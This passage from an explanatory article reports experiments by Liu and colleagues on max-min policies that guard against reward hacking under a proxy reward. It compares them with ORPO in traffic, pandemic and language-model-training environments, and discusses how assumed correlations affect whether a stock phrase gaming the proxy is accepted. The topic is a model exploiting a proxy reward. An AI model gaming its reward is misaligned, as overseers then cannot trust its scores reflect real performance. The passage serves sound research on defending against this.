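The experiments compared max-min policies with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises all movement away from the reference policy, including movement the proxy supports. The five test environments included traffic control, pandemic response and language model training. For language model training, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the true reward was a model with 8 billion. The max-min policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and competitive true rewards. The worst-case comparison favours the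 max-min method, which directly maximises that score. In traffic and pandemic control, however, the max-min policies also had higher average rewards and lower variance over 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, for a wide range of correlations.

The correlation is hard to know when the true reward is hidden. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment, settled on ones between 0.3 and 0.9, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best one. In the example, assuming a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97 changes the worst-case value of the stock phrase from −0.50 to +0.56, so the method would treat the phrase as an improvement. The method can also reject real improvements. If the reference policy solved problems in a new and correct way in 1% of its answers, a policy that always did so would have the same worst-case value as the phrase, −0.50.
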